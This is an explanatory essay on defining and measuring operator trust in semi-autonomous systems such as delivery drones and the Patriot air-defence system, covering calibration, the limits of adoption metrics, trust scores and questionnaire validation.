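# Measuring operator trust in semi-autonomous systems before designing for adoption

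## What operator trust is

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out part of a task by itself while a person supervises and can take over. Examples include aircraft autopilots and the driving-assistance functions of many cars. The operator is the person who supervises the system and is responsible for the task while the system does the work. Operator trust is, roughly, that person's attitude towards the system. Psychologists and engineers have studied it in earnest since the 1980s because it influences when operators leave a system alone and when they step in.

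Delivery drones are a convenient running example. At Wing, a drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, software plans each route, and the aircraft fly it, check their own condition and flag problems. Wing says its pilots sit in a remote office and oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. Wing (2024) announced that Australian regulators would let one pilot oversee up to 50 drones at a time, but Nelson (2026), in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*, reported that the company had since left the country. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a "flight coordinator" who would oversee the aircraft and intervene when safety required it. The agency would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case.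 The rule was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

A supervisor in such an office might have twelve drones in the air when one of them slows down over a street in gusting wind. She can let it sort itself out or take control. Partial autonomy creates this decision, because the drone can fly itself but she can also take over. Whenever she doesn't step in, she is making a choice, at least in the limited sense that she could have acted. With eleven other drones on the screen, she may not have noticed the gust. Leaving the system in charge is reliance, and taking control back is intervention. Dependence is the wider term for any behaviour by which an operator lets the system do or decide something.

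### A definition with two conditions

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) contains one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines. Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and asked how much of it applies to machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine.

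Uncertainty means the operator cannot be sure of the outcome. If the supervisor knew that the drone would land safely, she would not need to trust it, and Wisniewski et al. call trust irrelevant where the agent's help is certain. Vulnerability means she has something to lose, such as the aircraft or the safety of somebody below. If either condition is missing, certainty and control replace trust, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021). Researchers therefore have to build both conditions into their experiments. Some have paid performance bonuses to people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, and others have had people plan convoy routes under threat of a simulated attack. A study in which the machine never fails, or its failures have no consequences for the participants, may be measuring something other than trust.

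Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which is one step in a sequence they took from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The supervisor believes that this type of drone has coped with gusts before. She therefore feels that it will cope now (the attitude), means to leave it alone (the intention), and keeps her hands off the controls (the behaviour). The sequence can break at any step. An operator may trust an automatic function and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", using "reliance" for what is here called dependence.

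Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine, because real trust requires a trustee that can bear goodwill or honour a commitment, and a machine can do neither. On this view, people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) set out this argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and reply that, even if it is sound, whether people treat machines as things to trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. That reply seems sufficient for the study of operators, because the supervisor's attitude towards her drones affects what she does, whatever philosophers call it.

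### Six components, one of which is trust

Much of the research on trust in automation borrows its framework from a theory about trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why an employee trusts a particular manager, or a manager a particular employee. They complained that earlier writers had confused trust with its causes and results. Their model separates these into six components.

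The first is perceived trustworthiness, which has three parts. Ability is skill within some domain, and it may not carry over to another: a manager might trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. A drone has skills, but it is hard to say what benevolence would mean for it. Lee and See therefore matched ability with performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intention). The supervisor might know that the drone has a good delivery record, but have only a rough idea of how it picks a spot to lower a parcel and not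 know whether its designers intended it to fly in such wind.

Propensity to trust is a person's general readiness to trust others, and it stays fairly stable across situations. It matters most before the person has any information about the particular trustee, so it would affect the supervisor's trust more on her first day than in her second year. It is distinct from gullibility, though the two are easy to confuse. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to score people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent. This surprising result comes from one condition of one experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that trusting people watch carelessly.

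The third component is trust itself, which Mayer and colleagues define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Holding this attitude involves no risk, so the supervisor can trust a drone even while it is sitting in its hangar.

The fourth is perceived risk, by which Mayer and colleagues mean what a person thinks she might gain or lose for reasons that have nothing to do with this particular trustee. For the supervisor that includes the weather and the number of people in the street. They propose that she compares the two levels. Write *T* for her trust and *R* for the risk she perceives:

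- if *T* > *R*, she takes the risk and leaves the drone in charge;
- if *R* > *T*, she doesn't, and takes over.

So she might leave a drone alone over an empty field but take control of it over a playground, even though she trusts it equally both times. When she leaves it alone, an observer learns that *T* was above *R* at that moment, but not by how much.

Mayer and colleagues give no common scale for trust and risk, so the comparison cannot be used as a formula. It also leaves out the risk of taking over, which matters a good deal to operators because the supervisor may fly worse by hand than the drone flies by itself. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* makes the same observation about the standard experiments, in which harm can follow whether people depend on the machine or on themselves. An operator's decision therefore depends partly on how she rates her own skill, which the 1995 model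 does not include as a separate factor.

The fifth component is risk-taking behaviour, where willingness becomes action. Mayer and colleagues insist that researchers measure it by what people do, and they count monitoring as an absence of risk-taking. By that standard, a supervisor who leaves the drone in charge while watching its camera feed has taken less risk than one who turns to other work, though a record of who was flying would look the same for both.

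The last stage is the outcome, which feeds back to the beginning. A safe landing raises the supervisor's view of the drone's ability, a crash lowers it, and the revised view informs her next decision. In the model, outcomes affect trust only by changing the drone's perceived qualities. A supervisor who takes over at every gust never finds out what the drone would have done, so her low trust may persist however good the drone is.

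*Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that only one of the six components is trust. People can also act as if they trust when they don't. Mayer and colleagues give the case of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, and add that people may cooperate because they have no alternative. Similarly, a supervisor whose employer forbade manual flying would leave every drone flying itself, whether or not she trusted it. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by about the same amount on advice from either. Taking moral advice is very different from supervising aircraft, so this study shows that attitude and behaviour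 can differ but gives little indication of how often they do among operators.

Lee and See call trust an attitude, whereas the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to an intention. Wisniewski et al. reconcile the two accounts with the example of a car's navigation system. You believe the system will probably get you there on time, which is the attitude, and you are therefore willing to follow its route, which is the intention. On this reading, the attitude corresponds to what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, one step earlier in their model. The distinction is not always clear in practice, and Everett and colleagues doubt that we can always separate what people expect of a system from their trust in it, or even that we should. "Trust" here means the attitude. Both accounts distinguish it from behaviour, which is the most important distinction for measurement.

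### When trust fits the system

Perceived trustworthiness is the operator's belief about how much a system deserves trust, while trustworthiness is how much it actually does. Everett and colleagues stress that the two can differ, since people may doubt a sound system or think well of a bad one. Engineers can make a drone safer, but they can't directly control what its supervisor thinks of it.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A match on average isn't enough. Suppose that a drone completes 98 per cent of its deliveries unaided in calm air and 82 per cent in gusts, that half its flights meet gusts, and that the supervisor's expectation of success can stand in for her trust. If she expects 90 per cent in all weathers, she is right on average, but she overtrusts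 the drone in gusts and distrusts it in calm air. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability makes little or no difference to it, and low temporal specificity, because it doesn't follow changes in capability from moment to moment. Trust can also lack functional specificity, as when an operator has a single opinion of the whole drone although it cruises well and lowers parcels badly.

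In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the corresponding terms for behaviour, distinguishing the use of automation from misuse, which is too much dependence on a system, and disuse, which is too little. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

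Overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse, but neither has to. A supervisor who overtrusts her drones in high wind will not misuse them if company procedure makes her land them by hand. A supervisor with too many drones to watch may rely on them more than she should even though she trusts them very little. Parasuraman and Riley named mental workload and risk, along with trust, as influences on use. They found that use was hard to predict because such factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

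### Inferring what nobody can see

Trust is a latent variable, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from things they can observe. In the same way, you might infer how much a colleague likes a certain café from how often he eats there. But if it is the only one within walking distance of the office, your count measures convenience at least as much as liking, even if it is accurate and anybody else would get the same number.

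The count lacked construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), an analysis of trust questionnaires, distinguishes construct validity from reliability, which in the statistical sense means consistency across occasions and across the people applying the measure. Counting café visits gives very consistent results but measures the wrong thing. A count of how often the supervisor takes control of her drones could have the same problem if it mostly reflected how windy the week had been.

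Checking whether a measure captures trust requires a definition of trust, and researchers disagree on one. Razin and Feigh found it defined as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a willingness, a form of confidence, and even as reliance itself. Unless trust is defined as reliance, an operator's trust can differ from their behaviour. Mayer and colleagues considered trust the most problematic part of their model to measure, and thought a survey or similar method would be needed to measure a person's willingness separately from the risks they are seen to take.

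## Why trust should be measured before anyone tries to change it

When operators leave a new system unused, its designers may blame a lack of trust. They might add a reassuring display, or send the operators on a course about how well the system works. Either remedy assumes that the operators trust the system too little, which the designers may never have checked. The argument for checking first has four steps:

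1. Operators can trust a system too much or too little, and a remedy for one error makes the other worse.
2. Designers cannot tell from the system alone which error its operators are making, or how large it is.
3. Two operators of the same system can be wrong in opposite directions.
4. Nobody can tell whether a change altered trust without knowing what trust was before.

A designer who wants calibrated trust therefore has to measure trust before doing anything about it, and has to measure it operator by operator.

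### Which way, how far and in whom

People who work on trust in technology start from different assumptions about whether users usually trust it too little or too much. Anderson and Mun, in *Technology Trust*, a 2021 presentation on robots for bomb disposal, describe the problem as "technology rejection due to a lack of trust". Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, report that the bigger problem among the general public is trusting AI too much, at least at first. They write that most people assume a product will work as advertised until it doesn't. Both pairs may be right about the people they have in mind. Some of the serving and former military personnel Anderson and Mun interviewed had been seriously injured when equipment failed, which would make anyone wary. But a designer can't assume that what holds for bomb-disposal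 technicians also holds for drone supervisors.

In a single office, some supervisors may trust a system too little and others too much. Suppose the software on a fleet of delivery drones is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a garden is clear enough to lower a parcel into. Half the supervisors believe it is right 70 per cent of the time, and the other half believe 99 per cent. These beliefs again stand in for trust. Over 1,000 deliveries, the software makes 50 mistakes. The wary supervisors expect 300, so they check the camera before nearly every drop and have less time for their other drones. The confident supervisors expect 10 and rarely check it.

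The company adds a display that shows a large green tick whenever the software decides to go ahead. Suppose this raises the wary supervisors' belief to 85 per cent and the confident supervisors' to 99.8 per cent.

| | Mistakes expected per 1,000 before the display | Mistakes expected after it | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary supervisors | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Confident supervisors | 10 | 2 | 50 |
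| Average | 155 | 76 | 50 |

A designer who sees only the averages will conclude that the display worked. Since 76 is still more than 50, she may even decide that the supervisors need more reassurance. But the confident supervisors, who already expected too few mistakes, now expect a fifth as many as before. Although their belief rose by less than one percentage point, someone who expects 2 mistakes in 1,000 has little reason to check at all. If lowering a parcel onto a child is much worse than wasting a few seconds on a camera check, the harm from the confident group making fewer checks could outweigh the time the wary group saves.

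Telling all the supervisors the true record, 50 mistakes in 1,000, should bring the two groups closer together, though the effect may be less neat in practice. Razin and Alexander cite research in which people did not examine a system's explanations critically and the mere appearance of openness reassured them. They also point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, so a purchaser should be careful about accepting a vendor's word that trust is too low.

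The baseline matters again once the display is in place, because without it the designer can't tell whether a supervisor's later estimate of 85 per cent is a rise, a fall or no change. Even a baseline isn't enough, because trust also changes with experience. Three months of uneventful deliveries might have reassured the wary supervisors without any display. Also, if the designer gives the display only to the supervisors with the lowest scores, some will score higher next time because their first scores were low by chance. She can deal with both problems by having similar supervisors work without the display for a while and comparing the two groups.

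### Why adoption figures are a poor substitute

Adoption is much easier to count than trust. The company knows how many drones it flies and how often supervisors leave them alone, so it might be too quick to treat those figures as evidence of trust.

Adoption doesn't necessarily show that operators trust a system, because the person who adopts it is often not the person who operates it. The operator may have no choice about using it, like the supervisor whose employer forbade manual flying. Razin and Alexander describe a less obvious case, in which a system gives its operator so many explanations that she has no capacity left to do anything but depend on it. Usage would then rise as the design got worse. Good results don't necessarily show trust either. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, crews often reached qualifying gunnery scores while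 reporting low to moderate trust and doing many tasks by hand.

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis introduced in the 1980s, is a better-developed way to study adoption. It predicts whether a person will intend to use a technology from two beliefs: how much she thinks it would improve her performance at work (perceived usefulness) and how free of effort she thinks it would be to use (perceived ease of use). For example, a supervisor should intend to use the landing software if she thinks it would let her handle more drones and take no effort to learn. Researchers measure both beliefs and the intention with short questionnaires, which makes the model convenient, and it has greatly influenced research into why people accept new technology.

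The acceptance model has a weaker record of predicting whether people keep using something than whether they start. Anderson and Mun (2021), in *Technology Trust*, cite a 2002 study by McKnight and colleagues in which the model's variables did not predict use beyond initial acceptance. That study was about e-commerce, so it is only indirect evidence about operators, but continued use is nearly all of their job. *Identifying Underlying Factors Affecting Robot Use*, a thesis on robots in high-risk settings, adds that acceptance models have tended to ignore barriers such as operational risk and lack of trust. In its experiments, both influenced how likely people were to use a robot.

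A more basic mismatch is that the model was built to explain acceptance and contains no term for how good the technology really is. The confident supervisors in the example, whose trust is the most dangerous, would probably score high on acceptance because they find the landing software useful and easy to use and intend to keep using it.

### A score in place of experience

Operators usually learn how far to trust a system by using it. In bomb disposal, learning this way is slow and expensive, and it can injure people. In *Technology Trust*, a research proposal from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Anderson and Mun (2019) therefore asked whether something else could replace experience. They distinguished experience-based trust, which comes from direct use, from reason-based trust, which comes from things like reputation and training. Their interviewees had stressed hands-on experience, but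 had also treated a system's reputation within the team as equal to personal experience. Anderson and Mun hypothesized that a "trust score" could substitute for experience and so influence whether people trusted a system at the start. In slides from the same year, they compared it to a credit score, which lets a bank lend to somebody it has never dealt with.

Anderson and Mun's HAL score is named for hardware, algorithms and links, which they likened to a robot's body, thoughts and senses. Each part earns 0 to 100 points, and the three are added for a total of 0 to 300. To make the format familiar to Marines, they copied it from the US Marine Corps fitness test, in which pull-ups, crunches and a three-mile run earn up to 100 points each. Because the parts are weighted equally, a robot with 100 points for hardware, 100 for links and 40 for algorithms gets the same 240 as one with 80 for each,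 although a technician might feel very differently about letting them act alone. Anderson and Mun left the choice of better weights to later research.

The planned experiment had a 2 × 3 design. One group of participants would see the trust score and another would not, and both groups would judge three systems: one on a tether, one under remote control and one autonomous. The outcomes were perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use and intention to use, all from the technology acceptance model. The 2021 version of the paper is nearly the same text, with a timetable for 2019 and no results.

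Results did appear in the slides for the 2021 symposium, but by then the idea had changed. By September 2019, Mun and Anderson (2019) had replaced the score in their main hypothesis with the way people receive technical information, as described in *Technology Trust*. The experiment therefore tested HAL as a format for describing robots. Of its 62 participants, 23 read the vendor's information about three systems, 20 read information arranged under the HAL headings, and 19 read what Anderson and Mun call operational information. They then filled in questionnaires at a naval conference centre.

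The HAL format raised only two of the four usefulness ratings, and only for the remotely controlled system. Anderson and Mun set the threshold for significance at p < 0.10. With twelve comparisons (four ratings for each of three systems), one significant difference would be unsurprising even if the format had no effect, though one of the two p-values was well below the threshold. Operational information raised acceptance in all cases. It also lowered the perceived risk of hardware failure, but not of failure in the algorithms or links. The level of automation made no detectable difference on average.

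*Technology Trust* (Anderson, 2021), the dissertation from the project, concludes that people cannot develop trust in high-risk scenarios without operational information. That conclusion is much stronger than the experiment can support. In a conference centre, participants only read about dangerous work and had nothing to lose, so one of Lee and See's two conditions for trust was missing. Anderson also measured trust as usefulness, ease of use and intention to use, so the study was about acceptance rather than trust.

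None of this tests the original score, which Anderson and Mun wanted both to stand in for experience and to collect data on the trust that people gain from experience. But a score that operators see influences their trust, so it can't measure that trust independently. Suppose a robot arrives with 240 points, its first users trust it partly for that reason, and their favourable reports help raise the score to 260. The next users see a better score although the robot hasn't changed.

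Information about a system can change trust even when it contains no proof of quality. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, an experiment on luggage screening, participants who read about an automated aid's functions trusted it more than participants who read nothing, although the description mentioned that the aid was new and had yet to establish its credibility. The informed participants also used the aid more appropriately, so influencing trust isn't bad in itself. Whether it's bad depends on how accurate the information is and how much the operator trusted the system to begin with. Anderson and Mun acknowledged that an inaccurate score could have a significant effect but did not study the question. For bomb disposal, this seems to be the most important question, since a technician who believes an inflated score may get hurt.

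A score built from a machine's attributes is best understood as an attempt to measure trustworthiness. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) distinguishes this from trust. Its proposed metric for the US defence department consists of checklists about how developers built a system, such as whether they defined the limits of safe operation and gave users a way to report bad recommendations. Testers use the answers to plan their tests. A metric like this describes only the system, so anyone who wants to know whether operators' trust is calibrated still has to measure that trust separately and compare the two.

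### The Patriot shootings

Razin and Alexander use Patriot, a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, as their main example of what can happen when testers ignore trust. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account. Hawley, an army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and warned about it in advance, so he knows the case well but also has a stake in how people tell it.

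Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its developers took the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded skies, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies that involved Hawley found the software too brittle for this, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

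In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they had too little time to manage each step themselves. The army came home delighted with Patriot, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft and the deaths of 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia when the system failed to engage a missile. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, in which he argued for caution with automatic mode. His argument had no effect, and the army went on to reduce both the training and the experience of its crews.

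During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could double-check the target before a launcher fired. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

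Adoption figures would not have helped the army foresee the shootings. The army was using Patriot eagerly, and according to Razin and Alexander the system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. Prewar tests had included hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, but friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war, many with features that the tests had lacked. Razin and Alexander say that in both shootings the operators had time to examine the track and stop the engagement, but did not because the army had trained them to trust the system. Hawley agrees that the crews did as they were trained, and thought the reprimand an army board recommended for the officer in the F-18 case was undeserved.

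It is unclear how much of this a measurement of trust would have prevented. Hawley infers the crews' trust from their training, their commanders' attitude and what they did, and reports no measurement from before the war. A survey in 2002 might well have found very high trust, and comparing that with the close calls of 1991 might have alarmed somebody. But the army had already failed to act on a written warning, so it might have ignored a survey too. The F-18 case also fits the explanation less well than the Tornado case. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would make the system fire, so he wasn't leaving a decision to the system because he trusted it. A survey that asked only about trust could easily have missed this problem, which might have shown up if operators had been asked what each mode did.

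The shootings also made the system much less useful to the army. After the second one, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, although an incoming missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war, and the restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote. He also warns that when many missiles arrive at once, operators who trust the automation too little may try to control too much themselves, and the attack may overwhelm them. Simply teaching Patriot crews to trust the system less would therefore be a poor remedy. Hawley recommends that crews learn through experience when the system can be trusted, gradually building the costly kind of trust that Anderson and Mun hoped to replace.

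### Improving the system instead

Another possible lesson from Patriot is that the army needed better software. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, traces the computer malfunction to a disconnect between the army's users and the software contractors during development, though it accepts that human error played a part. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, generalises the point, describing brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It calls for certification before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is fielded. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and machines work together, object to promoting trust as a design goal at all. On this view, designers should improve the system or help people use it correctly, instead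 of trying to make them trust it.

Much of this is right, and it is compatible with measuring first. The purpose of measuring is to find out whether operators' trust fits the system, and sometimes the operators will be right that the system is bad. If the landing software really were right only 70 per cent of the time, the wary supervisors' trust would be calibrated, and the company should fix the software instead of trying to change their trust.

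Improving the system doesn't correct trust by itself, and it can make the mismatch larger. Suppose an update cuts the software's mistakes from 50 in 1,000 to 5. Supervisors who still expect 300 were wrong by a factor of six and are now wrong by a factor of sixty. Those who still expect 10 were far too confident and are now slightly too cautious. Razin and Alexander recommend considering trust from the start of development and continuing to measure it in service, partly because updates and learning can change AI systems.

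Helping people use a system correctly also requires knowing why they use it incorrectly. A supervisor who keeps cancelling safe drops may distrust the software, be following a cautious company rule, or be unable to see on her screen what the drone has detected. Comparing her decisions with the right answers can reveal the needless cancellations but not the reason for them, and each reason calls for a different fix. Measuring trust helps to tell these reasons apart. The objection is strongest where operators already accept a system's good decisions and catch its bad ones, since a low trust score may not need fixing there.

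The US defence department has begun to treat calibration as something to measure in its own right. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, reports that the department started a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 and assigned an army laboratory to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in weapons that use AI.

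## Asking operators: trust questionnaires

Asking operators how much they trust a system is the most direct way to find out, and the most common. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Trust is an attitude, so operators can report it even when their behaviour doesn't show it. For example, a supervisor can say she distrusts a drone even if company rules oblige her to leave it flying. But she may also tell her employer what it wants to hear, or interpret a question differently from how its writer intended.

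In most trust questionnaires, or scales, people rate several statements, called items, from 1 to 7. Researchers average the ratings because the answer to any single item reflects more than trust. If the supervisor marks a drone down on dependability because of one flat battery last week, her other answers reduce the effect on her average.

### From 138 words to 12 statements

Engineers at the State University of New York at Buffalo developed the most widely used trust scale. They thought earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust, so in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) started from the words people associate with trust.

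The researchers collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which words related to trust and suggested more through their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which left 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in machines, some trust in other people, and some trust in general. Finally, 30 people each rated the similarity of every pair among 30 of the words, 435 pairs in all.

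Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis, a technique that groups things people judge to be alike, and wrote statements to represent the groups. For example, "deception", "lie", "betray", "phony" and three similar words became "The system is deceptive". The checklist, which they published in a journal in 2000, has five negative items, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven positive ones, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

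This is an unusually careful way to choose words, but the participants rated words, not a system they had used. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, found that the original article passed only six of their 13 checks. The article did not define trust or report a test of reliability or validity, and the reviewers could not tell whether anybody had tried out the 12 statements. The item "I am familiar with the system" is a strange thing to count towards trust, since a supervisor may be very familiar with a drone because it keeps going wrong.

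### Longer and shorter alternatives

Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 items and covers more topics. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), it includes "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me", "The developers are trustworthy" and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems". In the terms used earlier, these concern performance, process, purpose and the operator's general propensity to trust, respectively. That breadth helps a designer find out why trust is low. But averaging all 19 items would mix trust with its causes, so a supervisor's general caution about machines could by itself lower her score.

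The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a nine-item questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, describe its two parts, which cover how well users understand the system and how well they think it performs. They recommend it for "any human using any system", which is a very broad recommendation for such a short questionnaire.

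The part on understanding needs particular care because it records how well operators think they understand the system. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores, and found almost no correlation (0.055). All three studies came from one research programme and concerned AI in general, so operators may judge their knowledge of a system they use every day much better. Still, a company that wants to know whether its supervisors understand the landing software should test them on it.

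At the other extreme, many researchers ask only one question, such as how much the operator trusts the system, and others ask two. Razin and Feigh, who compared the most cited trust questionnaires, describe two common pairs: trust in the automation and confidence in oneself, and trust and distrust. Asking about both trust and self-confidence seems especially useful when operators can take over. If a supervisor rates both her trust in a drone and her confidence in flying it herself at 3 out of 7, her low trust gives her little reason to take control.

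### Checking that the items belong together

When several items are supposed to measure one thing, people who give a high rating to one should tend to give high ratings to the others. Researchers call this internal consistency and usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary by about the same amount, alpha depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

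α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an average correlation of 0.5 between items, alpha is 0.75 for three items and 0.92 for twelve, even though the items in the longer scale are no more closely related. Razin and Feigh want alpha to exceed 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They also want it below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure only one thing, so researchers also use factor analysis. They look for sets of items whose ratings rise and fall together from person to person, and treat each set as the result of a hidden factor. An item's loading shows how closely it follows a factor. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers derive the sets from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the sets in advance and check how well these reproduce the correlations between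 items, preferably in answers from new people.

Neither Cronbach's alpha nor factor analysis can identify what a scale measures. Twelve items about how much a supervisor likes her drone might have a high alpha and load on one factor, even though they measure liking rather than trust. To find out whether a scale measures trust, researchers have to compare its scores with something else. They can check whether scores differ between good and bad systems, correlate with related attitudes, and predict what people intend to do.

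### The 2025 validation and a three-item version

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) did all of this for the Jian checklist, using current kinds of AI. In each of their first two studies, 270 people in the United States read a short description of one AI system. In the first study, the system was a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, and it performed either well or badly. The second study replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app and varied the system's integrity instead of its performance.

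People gave the better systems much higher scores, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations in every comparison, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Scores also tended to rise with people's general readiness to trust machines, although not consistently when the system performed badly. They mostly had no detectable relationship with readiness to trust other people. This is a problem for applying the model of Mayer and colleagues to machines without adjustment, because propensity to trust in that model means propensity to trust people.

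Trust scores, age, education, these two propensities and the version of the system that people had read about together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in their intention to use it. But intentions are easier to predict than actions, and McGrath and colleagues call for studies of what people do. The result is also less impressive than it looks because the questions about trust and intention overlap. Someone who has just agreed that she can trust an assistant would sound inconsistent if she then said she would not follow its recommendation.

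Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues picked the three that performed best. People rate how confident they are in the AI assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The researchers then tested the short version on new samples of 182 and 180 people, half of whom answered the full checklist. Both versions separated good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about equally well. The short version did so even when the systems differed in integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity.

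The short version had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92, whereas Razin and Feigh recommend 0.15 to 0.50. This may be partly because half the participants read about a good system and half about a bad one, which would push all three answers up or down together. But the three items are also nearly the same question. The short version is fine for quickly measuring an operator's overall attitude, but it won't show which part of the system the operator distrusts.

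All four studies are also limited because they compared obviously good systems with obviously bad ones, and the participants had only read about them. A company that has reduced its landing software's mistakes from 50 to 40 in 1,000 would be looking for a much smaller change in trust, among people with years of experience and something to lose.

### Is distrust just low trust?

The Jian checklist has five items about distrust. To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the ratings on these items, so that a 7 for "The system is deceptive" counts as 1. This makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because ratings of trust and distrust in their study had a correlation of about −0.95.

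They calculated that correlation across words, however, not across people. It means that words closely related to trust, such as "reliability", are far from distrust in meaning. It doesn't follow that a person who trusts a system can't also distrust it. A supervisor who knows that the two words are opposites might still trust her drone to cruise and distrust it when it lowers parcels.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the question on people's ratings of AI systems. Each of their 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one of the two behaving well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants rated both systems on the Jian checklist, and the researchers compared a model in which all 12 items reflect one factor with a model that has separate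 factors for trust and distrust. These are the results on three standard measures of fit:

| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A two-factor model fits clearly better, although it still misses the RMSEA target by a fair margin. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. In their exploratory analysis, "I am wary of the system" loaded on both, which seems reasonable because a good supervisor may stay wary of a drone she trusts.

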